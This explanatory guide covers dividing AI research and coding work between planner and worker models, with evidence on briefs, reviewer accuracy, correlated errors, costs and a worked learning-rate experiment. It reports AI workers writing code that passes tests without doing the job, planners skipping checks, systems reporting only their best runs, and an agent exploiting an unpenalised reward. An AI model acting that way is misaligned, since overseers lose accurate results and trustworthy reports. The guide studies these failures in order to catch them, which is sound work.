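Gu and Lin's two planners wrote very different briefs under the same instruction. GPT-6.1-Sol's briefs averaged 45 words and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 130. One task was to add module-loading options to the interpreter for ABS, a programming language. Sol's brief was to inspect the module loader, cache and tests, identify the files and functions to change, and report in at most 150 words. Opus's brief gave the location of the code and limited the report to facts, such as which directory the loader starts from when it resolves a path and whether it keeps a cache of loaded modules.

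Sol left its worker to decide which functions needed changing, which is partly a design decision. Opus kept that decision for itself and had its worker report how the code currently worked.

Sol also used its workers later than Opus did. Only 25% of the workers' turns came before Sol's first edit, compared with 59% for Opus. A short brief may be enough for work that follows an edit, such as running tests, because the code and the test output supply the details. In a later brief, Opus told the worker to check whether each failing test had also failed before the change, which would keep the worker from investigating faults that the change didn't cause.

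The extra 85 words are roughly 115 tokens, which cost less than half a cent even at Fable 5.2's price. Gu and Lin didn't test both styles with the same planner, so the results don't show which is better. For research, a longer brief is safer whenever the worker's answer will shape an experiment's design, since the worker otherwise lacks the context for the planner's decision.

### Anthropic's research system

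Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early planner-and-worker system that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The planner first saves its plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five workers in parallel. Each worker searches, judges what it has found and refines its next search. The planner waits for all of them, combines their findings and decides whether to start more. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

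Early versions of Anthropic's research system started as many as 50 workers for a simple question. Vague briefs also led workers to duplicate each other's work. When the planner wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also gave the planner guidelines for team size: one worker with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. The planner couldn't redirect workers while they ran, and one slow worker could hold up the whole system.

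With Claude Opus 4 as planner and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. The system did especially well on questions that could be split into independent searches, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

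The comparison didn't hold token use equal. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a different test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, though this doesn't mean that extra tokens produced 80% of the gain here. A single agent might also have scored much higher with four times the tokens, but Anthropic reports no such run. The 90.2% gain therefore includes the effect of doing more work as well as any benefit from using a planner.

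Some later comparisons control for this. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same allowance of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. At every allowance except the smallest, the single agent had the best score or was statistically tied with the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. If *C* is the full context, *M* the messages that agents derive from it and *Y* the correct answer, then

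*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Summarizing a context can't add information about the answer. The argument assumes that a single agent makes good use of everything in its context, which becomes less likely as the context grows. It also assumes that the messages come only from *C*. A worker that searches the web or runs an experiment brings back new facts, so the inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from delegating that kind of work.

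*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies, mostly of systems in which models debate an answer. Teams beat a single agent limited to one attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the agent could make several attempts. The equal-cost test in *SwarmBench* was more favorable to teams. On long survey articles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 alone with the same budget as the team, and 40.5 as the team's planner. Extra spending therefore accounts for about a third of the team's gain on that task. The planner could also use other small models as workers, which may explain part of the rest.

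### How well models combine reports

*SwarmBench* also tests how well models act as planners. It has 400 tasks of eight kinds, from downloading batches of files to tracing a software failure through logs. The planner has to divide the work, assign each part to one of six small models and combine their reports. It can't use tools or solve the task itself.

GPT-5.4 did best of the ten planners tested, with an average score of 50.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43.5 and the small Qwen3-30B scored 25.2. The highest score was only 10 for tracing software failures, the task closest to finding out why two training runs differ. A research group can let its planner read the logs itself, and newer planners may do better, but that low score is a good reason not to accept a diagnosis just because several workers contributed to it.

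A model also graded records of the runs on how well the planner divided the work, briefed its workers and combined their results. Combining received the lowest grades overall. It was hardest when the planner had to turn separate drafts into one article or fill a large table from many web searches. A person's grades for combining correlated with the model's at 0.73, so the model's grades are informative but imprecise.

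When a planner combines reports, it can wrongly trust its memory over a worker's evidence. In an example from *Lost in Delegation*, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the planner recalled 2022 and rejected the answer. When a report contradicts the planner's memory, the planner should check the source before choosing between them. Asking every worker for the same fields also makes contradictions between reports easier to spot.

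Leaving out the planner also causes problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. However, error amplification had no clear relationship with the final score.

Planners can improve with notes from earlier runs. On four kinds of *SwarmBench* task, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 notes containing useful workflows, tips and descriptions of each worker model's strengths and weaknesses. Its score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles. Removing the worker descriptions reduced performance the most. But notes from one kind of task can lower scores on another. With Haiku 4.5 as planner, notes from questions about long documents reduced the score for filling tables with web data from 19.1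 to 11.4. A research group should probably keep separate notes for, say, literature searches and failed training runs.

### When several workers write at once

Workers' output is harder to combine when they change the same files. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes Cursor's first attempt, which had no planners. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor then separated planners from workers, which solved most of these problems, though others remained.

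The table shows the failures Lin reports from Cursor's larger swarms and how the team dealt with them. The figures compare the old and new systems rebuilding the SQLite database, with Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated designs | Two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and never let two parts of the project decide the same question | 54 code packages, including three for SQL | 9 packages |
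| Planners in conflict | Two planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles contradictions | – | – |
| Merge conflicts | Workers edit the same file, then overwrite the other change or abandon their own | A neutral agent merges the changes | Over 70,000 conflicts in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Oversized files | Many workers each add a little to the same popular file | Workers flag the file, and the system blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up | 7,771 conflicts in the worst file | 47 in the worst file |

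The shared documents work because code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to it. When the decision changes, the agents can find all the code that has to change with it. A research project could similarly link its analysis scripts to a document defining each metric.

Most of the drop in merge conflicts came from making far fewer commits (saved sets of changes). The old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, and had about one conflict per commit. If the new system kept a steady pace, it had at most about one conflict for every two commits. Cursor introduced the remedies together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

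Lin's team also changed its mind about who should merge. It had removed an earlier "integrator" agent because all work had to pass through it, which left hundreds of workers waiting. Lin wrote then that workers could handle conflicts themselves. He later found them bad at it and added the neutral agent, which steps in only when there is a conflict.

Cursor gave its agents a shared guide for passing on discoveries. The agents write the guide, and every new agent receives it at the start. It has a line limit, so agents have to choose what is worth keeping. Lin calls the results promising but gives no figures for the guide's effect.

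### One writer or several

Yan advises against most parallel writing. In 2025, he argued that developers should by default rule out systems whose agents can't see one another's decisions. By April 2026, he had accepted using several agents if only one changes the code while the others search, advise or review. Gu and Lin follow nearly the same rule, instructing the planner to make the code changes itself.

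Cursor's SQLite project is compatible with this advice. Yan points out that the best-known projects with many agents had a simple goal that a program could check, and SQLite did too. Research code often can't be checked this way. If one worker averages the loss over tokens and another over passages, both scripts can run without errors and produce plausible numbers that the researcher can't compare.

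A single writer is therefore the better default for the code that defines an experiment, including the loss, the data split and the metrics. Workers can still read that code and run tests in parallel. A single writer also suits small projects, where setting up safeguards against conflicts would take more work than it saved.

It makes sense to have several workers write code at once when the planner has already decided how the parts fit together, each worker has its own files, and a test can catch a mismatch. Porting twenty evaluations to a new code base could meet these conditions. The planner would first port one evaluation itself, specify the input and output format, and save the old system's scores as reference values. Each worker would then port one evaluation in its own copy of the repository and report any change it needed in shared code, which the planner would make once for everyone.

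## Checking workers' results

Suppose the workers have ported all twenty evaluations and reported a score for each. The researcher will compare models across the whole set, so a single bad port can change the conclusion. The planner must decide which results to accept, and any check it uses will pass some wrong results and reject some correct ones.

Let *p* be the share of results the worker gets right, *a* the share of correct results the check rejects, and *s* the share of wrong results it catches. The probability that an accepted result is correct is

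*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

If workers are right 80% of the time, and a check rejects 10% of correct results and 70% of wrong ones, then 72% of all results are correct and pass, while 6% are wrong and pass. An accepted result is therefore correct about 92% of the time. The chance that twenty independent accepted results are all correct is only about 20%, compared with about 1% without a check. To raise that chance to 90%, the check would have to catch 98% of wrong results.

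The same check rejects 22% of results, and more than a third of the rejected results are correct. A rejection is therefore a reason to recheck the result, and doesn't prove that the worker failed.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | Example | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The ported script must reproduce the old score | Almost nothing once it exists | Anything the test's writer didn't think of |
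| Quoted evidence | The worker quotes a log entry, and a script looks for that exact text in the log | Almost nothing | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim, and evidence the worker left out |
| Rerun | Run the same command again, then with a new random seed | The computing time of each run | A bug that gives the same wrong answer every time |
| Review by another model | A reviewer reads the code change and looks for faults | From cents to several dollars | Faults that depend on other files or appear only when the code runs |
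| Independent replication | A second worker gets the question but not the code, and writes its own version | About as much as the original work | Mistakes in the shared brief or data |

The order is approximate, since rerunning a large training job costs far more than a review. Running the cheap checks first still makes sense, so that the planner doesn't request a review of code that crashes.

Tests can be wrong too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks for agents. The audit found 12 defects, which the benchmark's creators confirmed, and some of them made a task impossible to solve. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15, so a group could afford to audit its own tests before using them on workers, though an expert still has to judge the findings.

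AI reviewers find more errors when they actively check claims. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve review systems. Their own system, which had to retrieve the cited papers, found by far the most citation errors. On the astrophysics papers, Claude found more mathematical and numerical errors when it worked as an agent with tools than when it answered in a single call.

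### How many errors a reviewing model catches

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from open-source projects. Each contained a bug that a person later confirmed, but the reviewers weren't told that a bug was present. A review counted as a success if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug.

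| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44% | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | $0.24 |

Luna found nearly as many bugs as Sol for about a third of the cost, so a cheap model can be a useful reviewer. Samway and colleagues found that cheap verifiers barely raised the final score. Both results can be true, because a planner may already catch the same bugs or fail to fix the ones reported to it.

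Across the six frontier models in the study, 96% of reviews opened the faulty file, but only 56% correctly identified the bug. The models spent most of their time reading and ran code in 8% of their turns. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On two private code bases at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. A research group's own code probably resembles those private code bases more than it resembles a popular open-source project.

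Reviewers also accepted the code writer's claims. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both described it as working. A worker's confident report could mislead a planner in the same way.

These bugs come from the history of established projects, so the results don't directly measure how well a strong model catches a cheap worker's mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested that more directly in *Variation in Verification* (2025), though with older models and on math, knowledge and logic questions. Weak models' errors were easier to catch than strong models' errors. One 72-billion-parameter model caught 68% of the wrong math solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake.

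A weaker worker's accepted results can therefore be as reliable as a stronger one's. Suppose the weak worker is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the check rejects 10% of correct work from each. With those two catch rates, about 81% of accepted results would be correct for both workers. The weak worker would need more attempts, because only 67% of its results would pass, compared with 89% of the strong worker's.

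A stronger checker helped little on hard problems. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models judging short programs against a specification also often rejected correct ones, and that more elaborate instructions made this worse. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, although Opus 5 made about six comments per review. Their results therefore give an estimate of *s* but not of *a*.

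Reviewers do better with a narrower job. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole code bases without a particular change to examine, and the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Most of the other problems the agents reported were real, but they tended to be local faults such as wrong arithmetic. A planner should ask for a review after each bounded change, while the set of edits is still small.

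### When errors aren't independent

The 20% figure for twenty results assumes that each one fails independently. If every worker's brief names the wrong tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), all twenty ports will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Shared causes can make it more likely that all twenty are correct, because the errors are concentrated in fewer batches. But one mistake can then make every result in a batch wrong, and comparing the workers' results won't reveal it.

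A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the worker. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company, so a planner may overrate a smaller model from its own family.

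Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

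In the opening example, requiring two independent reviewers to approve each result would raise the chance that all twenty results are correct from 20% to 58%. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on both correct and wrong results, the chance would be only 31%. The correlation may be different for code than for chatbot answers, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

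On the same test, frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence, but the small judges were less accurate. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, the mixed group did better.

Escalating from one judge to another has the same weakness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a cheaper kind of grading model, even at high effort, so a cascade of the two gained little.

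### Writing the checks before the work

VeriMAP is a system whose planner writes the checks along with the subtasks. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The planner divides the task into subtasks and specifies which ones depend on others. It gives every input and output a name and a format.
2. For each subtask, it writes checks in Python or in plain language. A Python check might require a number to lie in a certain range, while a plain-language one might require a summary to mention a particular event.
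3. A cheap worker does the subtask without seeing the whole task. The system runs the Python checks, and another cheap model applies the plain-language ones.
4. If any check fails, the worker tries again with the error message or explanation. It gets three attempts.
5. If all three fail, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan. The system stops after five rounds.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini as the worker. They compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 alone, with a planner and workers with no checks, and with a version in which a general reviewer checked each result against its instructions.

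| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | Workers, no checks | Workers, general reviewer | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about several news articles) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition math) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

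Without checks, delegation made the results worse on every test. VeriMAP, which checks workers' results, did better than GPT-4.1 alone, though often by a small margin, such as three of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard. It also generally cost more than a single agent, by roughly a tenth of a cent per task. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, far below the 84.4% that Sonnet reached alone.

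Specific checks made replanning worthwhile. On BigCodeBench-Hard, replanning raised VeriMAP's score from 31.1% to 40.5%, but it did not improve the score of the version that used a general reviewer instead. That reviewer approved every wrong program, so the planner rarely received notice of a failure.

The planner's checks were still unreliable. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP accepted wrong programs on 23% of tasks and rejected correct ones on 22%. If these are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, its checks caught about 61% of wrong programs but rejected about half of the correct ones, and fewer than half of the programs it accepted were correct. A planner that can't solve a problem will struggle to write a test for the solution, and on Olympiads, VeriMAP accepted nearly every wrong answer.

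Planner-written checks should suit research code best where the planner knows something that must be true, whatever the experiment shows. For the penalty term, it could require that:

- setting the penalty's weight to zero gives exactly the old training loss on the same data
- a saved model's evaluation loss stays the same at every penalty weight
- the memorization test uses all 5,000 passages.

The second check would catch a penalty added to the shared loss function, and the third would catch a worker that sped up the evaluation by testing fewer passages. The worker should be unable to edit the checks. It also helps to keep one check hidden, because a worker that sees every error message may write code that passes the tests without doing the job. The harness should run the checks automatically, since a planner can skip them, as Quesma's sometimes did.

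### Giving reviewers different information

Cognition and Cursor have both described how they use reviewing agents. Their reports are company evidence about their own products, with no controlled comparison.

At Cognition, one agent reviews the code that another writes. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors and security flaws. He doesn't say how many bugs it misses, how many of its warnings are false, or how much the review costs.

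The review worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. The reviewer starts from the code change and looks up whatever else it needs, so it can question choices that the writer took from the user's instructions. It also avoids the long history that can make a model's decisions worse. The writer then uses those instructions to decide which findings to act on. Without that step, the agents can get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody requested.

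Lin says Cursor gave one reviewer the worker's full record, another only its output, and another only the code base. The team also tried different models. No single approach caught everything, but Lin says reviewers with different weaknesses worked well together. He suspects review contributed a lot to the quality of the SQLite runs, but gives no figures.

Giving reviewers different information may prevent shared errors better than using different models, since the frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' test had so much in common. One reviewer could receive the code and raw logs without the worker's explanation, so that it would be less likely to adopt the worker's reasoning. Another could receive the explanation and try to reproduce its main number, and would notice if the report didn't match the data.

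### When checking costs as much as the work

A review with Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 in Yang and colleagues' tests, while GPT-6.1-Sol completed a whole DeepSWE task for $2.11 in Gu and Lin's tests. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a thorough review can cost more than having a capable model do a modest task itself. Lin says review is much cheaper than the work it checks, which is more plausible for Cursor's thousand-dollar runs than for a small patch.

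What matters is the damage an error would do. If false alarms cost nothing, a review pays for itself when

(1 − *p*) · *s* · *L* > *c_v*,

where *L* is the cost of an undetected error and *c_v* the cost of the review. Suppose 20% of the workers' changes contain a bug, and reviewers catch bugs at the rates in Yang and colleagues' test. A Luna review is then worthwhile if a missed bug would cost more than about $5.50. Replacing Luna with Opus 5 costs another $2.35 and catches bugs in only 3% more of the changes, so it makes sense only if a missed bug would cost more than about $73. By that measure, Luna would be enough before a $50 training run, and Opus before a week of runs.

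A group can also try to improve one reviewer's results before adding others. Telling Sol to report more findings raised its success rate by about 5 points at a similar cost. Using several agents for each review added less than 3 points on average and cost 3.7 times as much.

### What to do after a failed check

| What happened | Next step |
|---|---|
| The worker crashed, timed out or used the wrong format | Retry with the same worker and give it the error message, at most twice |
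| The result looks right but fails the check | Examine the check before asking for changes |
| Two attempts fail in the same way, or the result fits the brief but not its purpose | Rewrite the brief and give it to a new worker |
| The brief is complete, but attempts keep failing in different ways | Restore the original files and escalate to a stronger model |
| The step turns out to need a design decision, or the planner would have to reread everything | The planner takes the work back |

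The limit of two retries is a judgement call, but some limit is necessary because each attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass. If the worker can't do a task and the check catches 70% of wrong results, there is a 66% chance that the planner accepts a wrong result within the three attempts, assuming the check's misses are independent.

Cost also limits retries. Suppose the planner will do the step itself if one more attempt fails. As in a cascade, the attempt saves money only if its chance of success is greater than the combined cost of the attempt and its check, divided by the cost of a frontier run. If the attempt costs $0.06, the check $2.97 and the frontier run $3.26, the attempt needs a chance of success above 93%, so the planner should do the step itself.

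Repeated reviews need a limit as well. Yan notes that Cognition's review cycles often find new bugs each time but can take a long time. According to *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), existing review tools struggle to catch defects when the evidence for them changes between revisions. After two or three rounds, it is probably better to have a new reviewer read the complete final change than have the old one check only the latest correction.

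### Why research conclusions are harder to check

A test can establish that the penalty code runs and leaves the evaluation unchanged, but not that the penalty reduces memorization. That conclusion also depends on whether the comparison was fair, how many runs the worker tried, and which ones it left out. Checking the conclusion may require new training runs.

The available measurements are discouraging. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) collects several, including Baumgärtner and Gurevych's finding that the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. If a check caught that share of errors and the other values in the opening example stayed the same, an accepted result would be correct 87% of the time, and the chance that all twenty accepted results were correct would fall to 6%.

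Errors are harder still to find from a paper alone. Son and colleagues tested models on published papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at best about one warning in sixteen was right. Chelate and Heuer found that models almost always detected flaws planted in statistical scripts, but also flagged 17–50% of correct scripts. A planner that acted on every warning would send back a lot of sound work.

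After finding a flaw, the planner also has to judge whether it matters. For example, if a worker used a different batch size for one of two runs, the planner has to decide whether that could explain the result. *Tampered ML* (2026) treats this judgment as a separate skill from finding the flaw, and tests whether models can predict how a changed method would affect a machine-learning result.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested automated auditors on four common flaws in research done by AI systems. The auditors detected all four much more accurately with the logs and code than with the paper alone. With the logs, for example, an auditor could see that a system had run many experiments and reported only the best. A worker should therefore save the settings and outcome of every run, including failed and discarded ones, so that the planner can compare the report with everything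 the worker tried.

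## Dividing an AI research project between planner and workers

A research group trains small language models and wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule would lower the models' loss for the same amount of computing. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the *schedule* sets how that rate changes over the run. The group's usual schedule, cosine decay, raises the rate to a peak in the first few hundred steps, then lowers it along a smooth curve to a tenth of the peak. The new schedule keeps the rate at its peak for 80% of the run, then lowers it in a straight line to zero.

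The project is invented, but its costs are realistic. Each run trains a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens in 20,000 steps. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about two hours on one modern GPU. At $2.50 an hour, a run costs $5. The schedule doesn't change the amount of work in a step, so two runs with the same model, batch size and number of steps use the same compute.

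The two schedules may work best at different peaks, so the planner tries three peaks for each. It then trains five more models for each schedule at its best peak, with new random seeds. These 16 runs cost $80. If the planning, coding and analysis take as much model work as five of the first section's 100-step runs, they cost about $16 on Claude Fable 5.2. Even free workers would save at most that $16, while a mistake that spoils all eight runs of one schedule wastes $40. The planner should therefore hand over only steps where it can catch an error cheaply, preferably before the GPUs start.

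### Who does what at each stage

| Stage | Who does the work | Brief for the workers | Check | Return to the frontier model when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Frontier model and researcher | Find earlier tests of similar schedules in papers and in the group's logs, and quote each result | A script finds every quotation in its source | An earlier test seems to answer the question already |
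| Designing the experiment | Frontier model | Report the settings, seeds and final losses of the last 20 baseline runs | A script recalculates the spread from the logs | The old runs differ in ways that make their spread a poor guide |
| Writing code | Frontier model | List everything in the code and the settings files that depends on the number of training steps, then run the tests | Both schedules give the expected learning rate at six chosen steps | The worker finds a setting that the plan doesn't mention |
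| Running jobs | A script, with a cheap model on call | Launch the listed runs and restart crashed ones without changing any training setting | The logged learning rate, batch size and token count match the plan | A run can't finish without a changed setting |
| Analysing results | Cheap model | Run the analysis script that the planner wrote beforehand, and list every run, including failed ones | A second worker recalculates the averages from the raw logs | A run is missing, the best peak is at the edge of the range, or the gap is surprisingly large |
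| Judging what they show | Frontier model, then researcher | List every difference between the two sets of runs apart from the schedule | The researcher reads the logs behind the main claim | The workers disagree about whether the comparison was fair |

The planner writes the new schedule itself because the function is only about ten lines long, and a brief would cost nearly as much to write as the code. In a larger project, such as porting a whole training script, a cheap model could do the third stage under the conditions the coding experiments suggest.

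### Settling the design before the first run

A worker reads the old logs and reports that identical runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.004 in their final loss. The planner uses this figure to choose the number of runs. With *n* runs per schedule, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages extends

*t* · *s* · √(2/*n*)

on either side, where *s* is the standard deviation and *t* a multiplier that depends on *n*. Five runs each give 2.31 × 0.004 × √(2/5), or about 0.006. The planner also writes down, before seeing any result, that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't be worth a change of schedule.

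"Fixed compute" also doesn't specify how much tuning each schedule gets. If the new schedule gets ten trial runs to find its best peak learning rate and the old one gets none, the final runs use equal compute, but the new schedule has used more in total. A worker told to "get the best result from the new schedule" could easily create this imbalance. Giving each schedule three trial runs avoids it, provided that neither schedule's best peak is at the edge of the range tested. If one is, the planner has to extend the search for both.

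### Running experiments with AgentJet

*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published example of delegating the fourth stage. AgentJet is Alibaba's software for training language-model agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In its research pipeline, a leader plans several stages of experiments and sends each one to a worker on a GPU server. The worker prepares the software, starts the training, handles crashes and writes its results to a shared folder. The leader collects the results and either plans another stage or writes up its conclusion.

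The leader's briefs, called blueprints, have eight fields: the purpose, the code, the software environment, the configuration file, a suggested command, a results folder, a time limit, and notes. A blueprint for the final baseline runs of the schedule project could read:

> **Purpose:** Train the five final baseline models. We are comparing learning-rate schedules, so the peak learning rate, batch size, data order and number of steps must stay as listed.<br>
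> **Code and environment:** /exp/schedule at the tagged version, environment lr-test.<br>
> **Configuration:** configs/cosine.yaml, seeds 11 to 15.<br>
> **Command:** python train.py --config configs/cosine.yaml --seed N. You may change only the file paths and the GPU number.<br>
> **Results:** For every run, including failed ones, save the settings, the learning rate at every 100th step and the final validation loss in /results/cosine.<br>
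> **Time limit:** Three hours per run.<br>
> **Notes:** The learning rate at the last step should be a tenth of the peak. Stop and report if it isn't, or if the GPU runs out of memory.

A worker can safely fix a missing package, but it has to send any change to a training setting back to the planner. Fu and colleagues let workers modify the suggested command to suit the machine and recover from problems such as running out of memory. A worker could solve a memory problem by halving the batch size. The run would finish normally, but it would process only half the tokens over the same number of steps, so it would no longer use the same compute as the other runs. Doubling the steps would restore the compute, but the comparison would still be unfair, because the model would have trained with a different batch size and number of steps from the others.

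Several features of the pipeline make the work easier for a weak model. Workers get a simpler set of commands for controlling remote servers, and the software helps them recover when network or permission errors leave them stuck. They also get instructions for watching a job through a terminal program that can wake them as soon as the job crashes, which is better than checking a log file at fixed intervals. In the schedule project, this would also save the planner from rereading its context every two hours.

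Fu and colleagues say that with these guardrails, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 can serve as both leader and worker. They report no model costs and no scores for a frontier model in either role, so it is unclear how much quality this setup loses or how much money it saves. The guardrails help with operating servers, which is mainly the worker's job, but do little to help a leader decide what an experiment means.

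They argue that closed models cost too much for long research runs, but whether that's true depends on what the GPUs cost. In their main case study, the agents ran 19 jobs on eight GPUs each over about three days. If each job lasted five hours, the jobs used 760 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,900 at $2.50 an hour. A frontier leader that wrote a few dozen blueprints and read the results would probably cost far less. A cheaper leader therefore seems unlikely to save money if it causes even one unnecessary round of experiments.

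### A baseline that passes every test

Suppose the blueprint for the schedule project had left out the note about the final learning rate. The group's settings file came from an earlier project with runs of 40,000 steps. In the brief for the third stage, the planner asked for every place "in the code" that used the number of steps, so the worker didn't open the settings files. The new runs stop at 20,000 steps, but the cosine decay is still set to 40,000 in the file.

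Leaving aside the short climb at the start, the cosine schedule sets the learning rate at step *t* to

*η*(*t*) = *η*_max · [0.1 + 0.45 · (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))],

where *η*_max is the peak and *T* the length of the decay. With *T* = 20,000, the baseline would finish at a tenth of its peak. With *T* = 40,000, it finishes at 55% of its peak. Models usually improve a good deal as the learning rate falls near the end of training, and the baseline never gets that benefit. The new schedule takes its length from the actual run, so it falls all the way to zero.

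The code passes every test. The schedule function returns the right value for the numbers it receives, all the runs finish, and both schedules process 3 billion tokens. The baseline models average a loss of 3.092, and the new ones average 3.061. The gap of 0.031 is five times the width of the interval on either side, and it appears with every seed.

Most of the checks from the previous section also miss the mistake. Another run with a new seed gives the same gap, and a second worker who recalculates the averages gets the same numbers. A reviewer who reads the code change has no reason to open an old settings file. Even an independent replication repeats the error if it starts from that file. The mistake is easy to catch by comparing the logged learning rate with the plan, or by asking why the gap is three times the gain the planner considered worth having. The work should go back to the frontier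 model as quickly after a surprising result in favor of the new idea as it does after a crash.

The group corrects the file and repeats all eight baseline runs, because the faulty decay may also have changed which peak looked best. The new baseline averages 3.066. The gap is now 0.005, with an interval from about −0.001 to 0.011, so the data no longer show a reliable gain.

A data leak could produce the same false result even with a correct learning rate. If a worker rebuilt the training data after the baseline runs and accidentally included some validation passages, only the new models would have trained on them. The planner can guard against this by recording a fingerprint of the data with every run and having a script search the training data for validation passages. A leak that affects both schedules equally distorts the comparison less, but it still artificially lowers the losses and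 may favor whichever schedule memorizes more.

Fu and colleagues report a case in which working code produced a misleading score. An AI coding agent built a complete training program for a word game, "Who is the Spy", from a plain-language description. The average reward rose from 0.73 to 0.96 in 39 steps, which looked like successful training. Nothing in the reward curve showed a problem, but when the researchers read the games, they found that players were mostly repeating each other's descriptions, which the reward function didn't penalize. After a short correction, the reward started at about −0.10 and took roughly 90 steps to reach 0.90.

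### Telling a gain from noise

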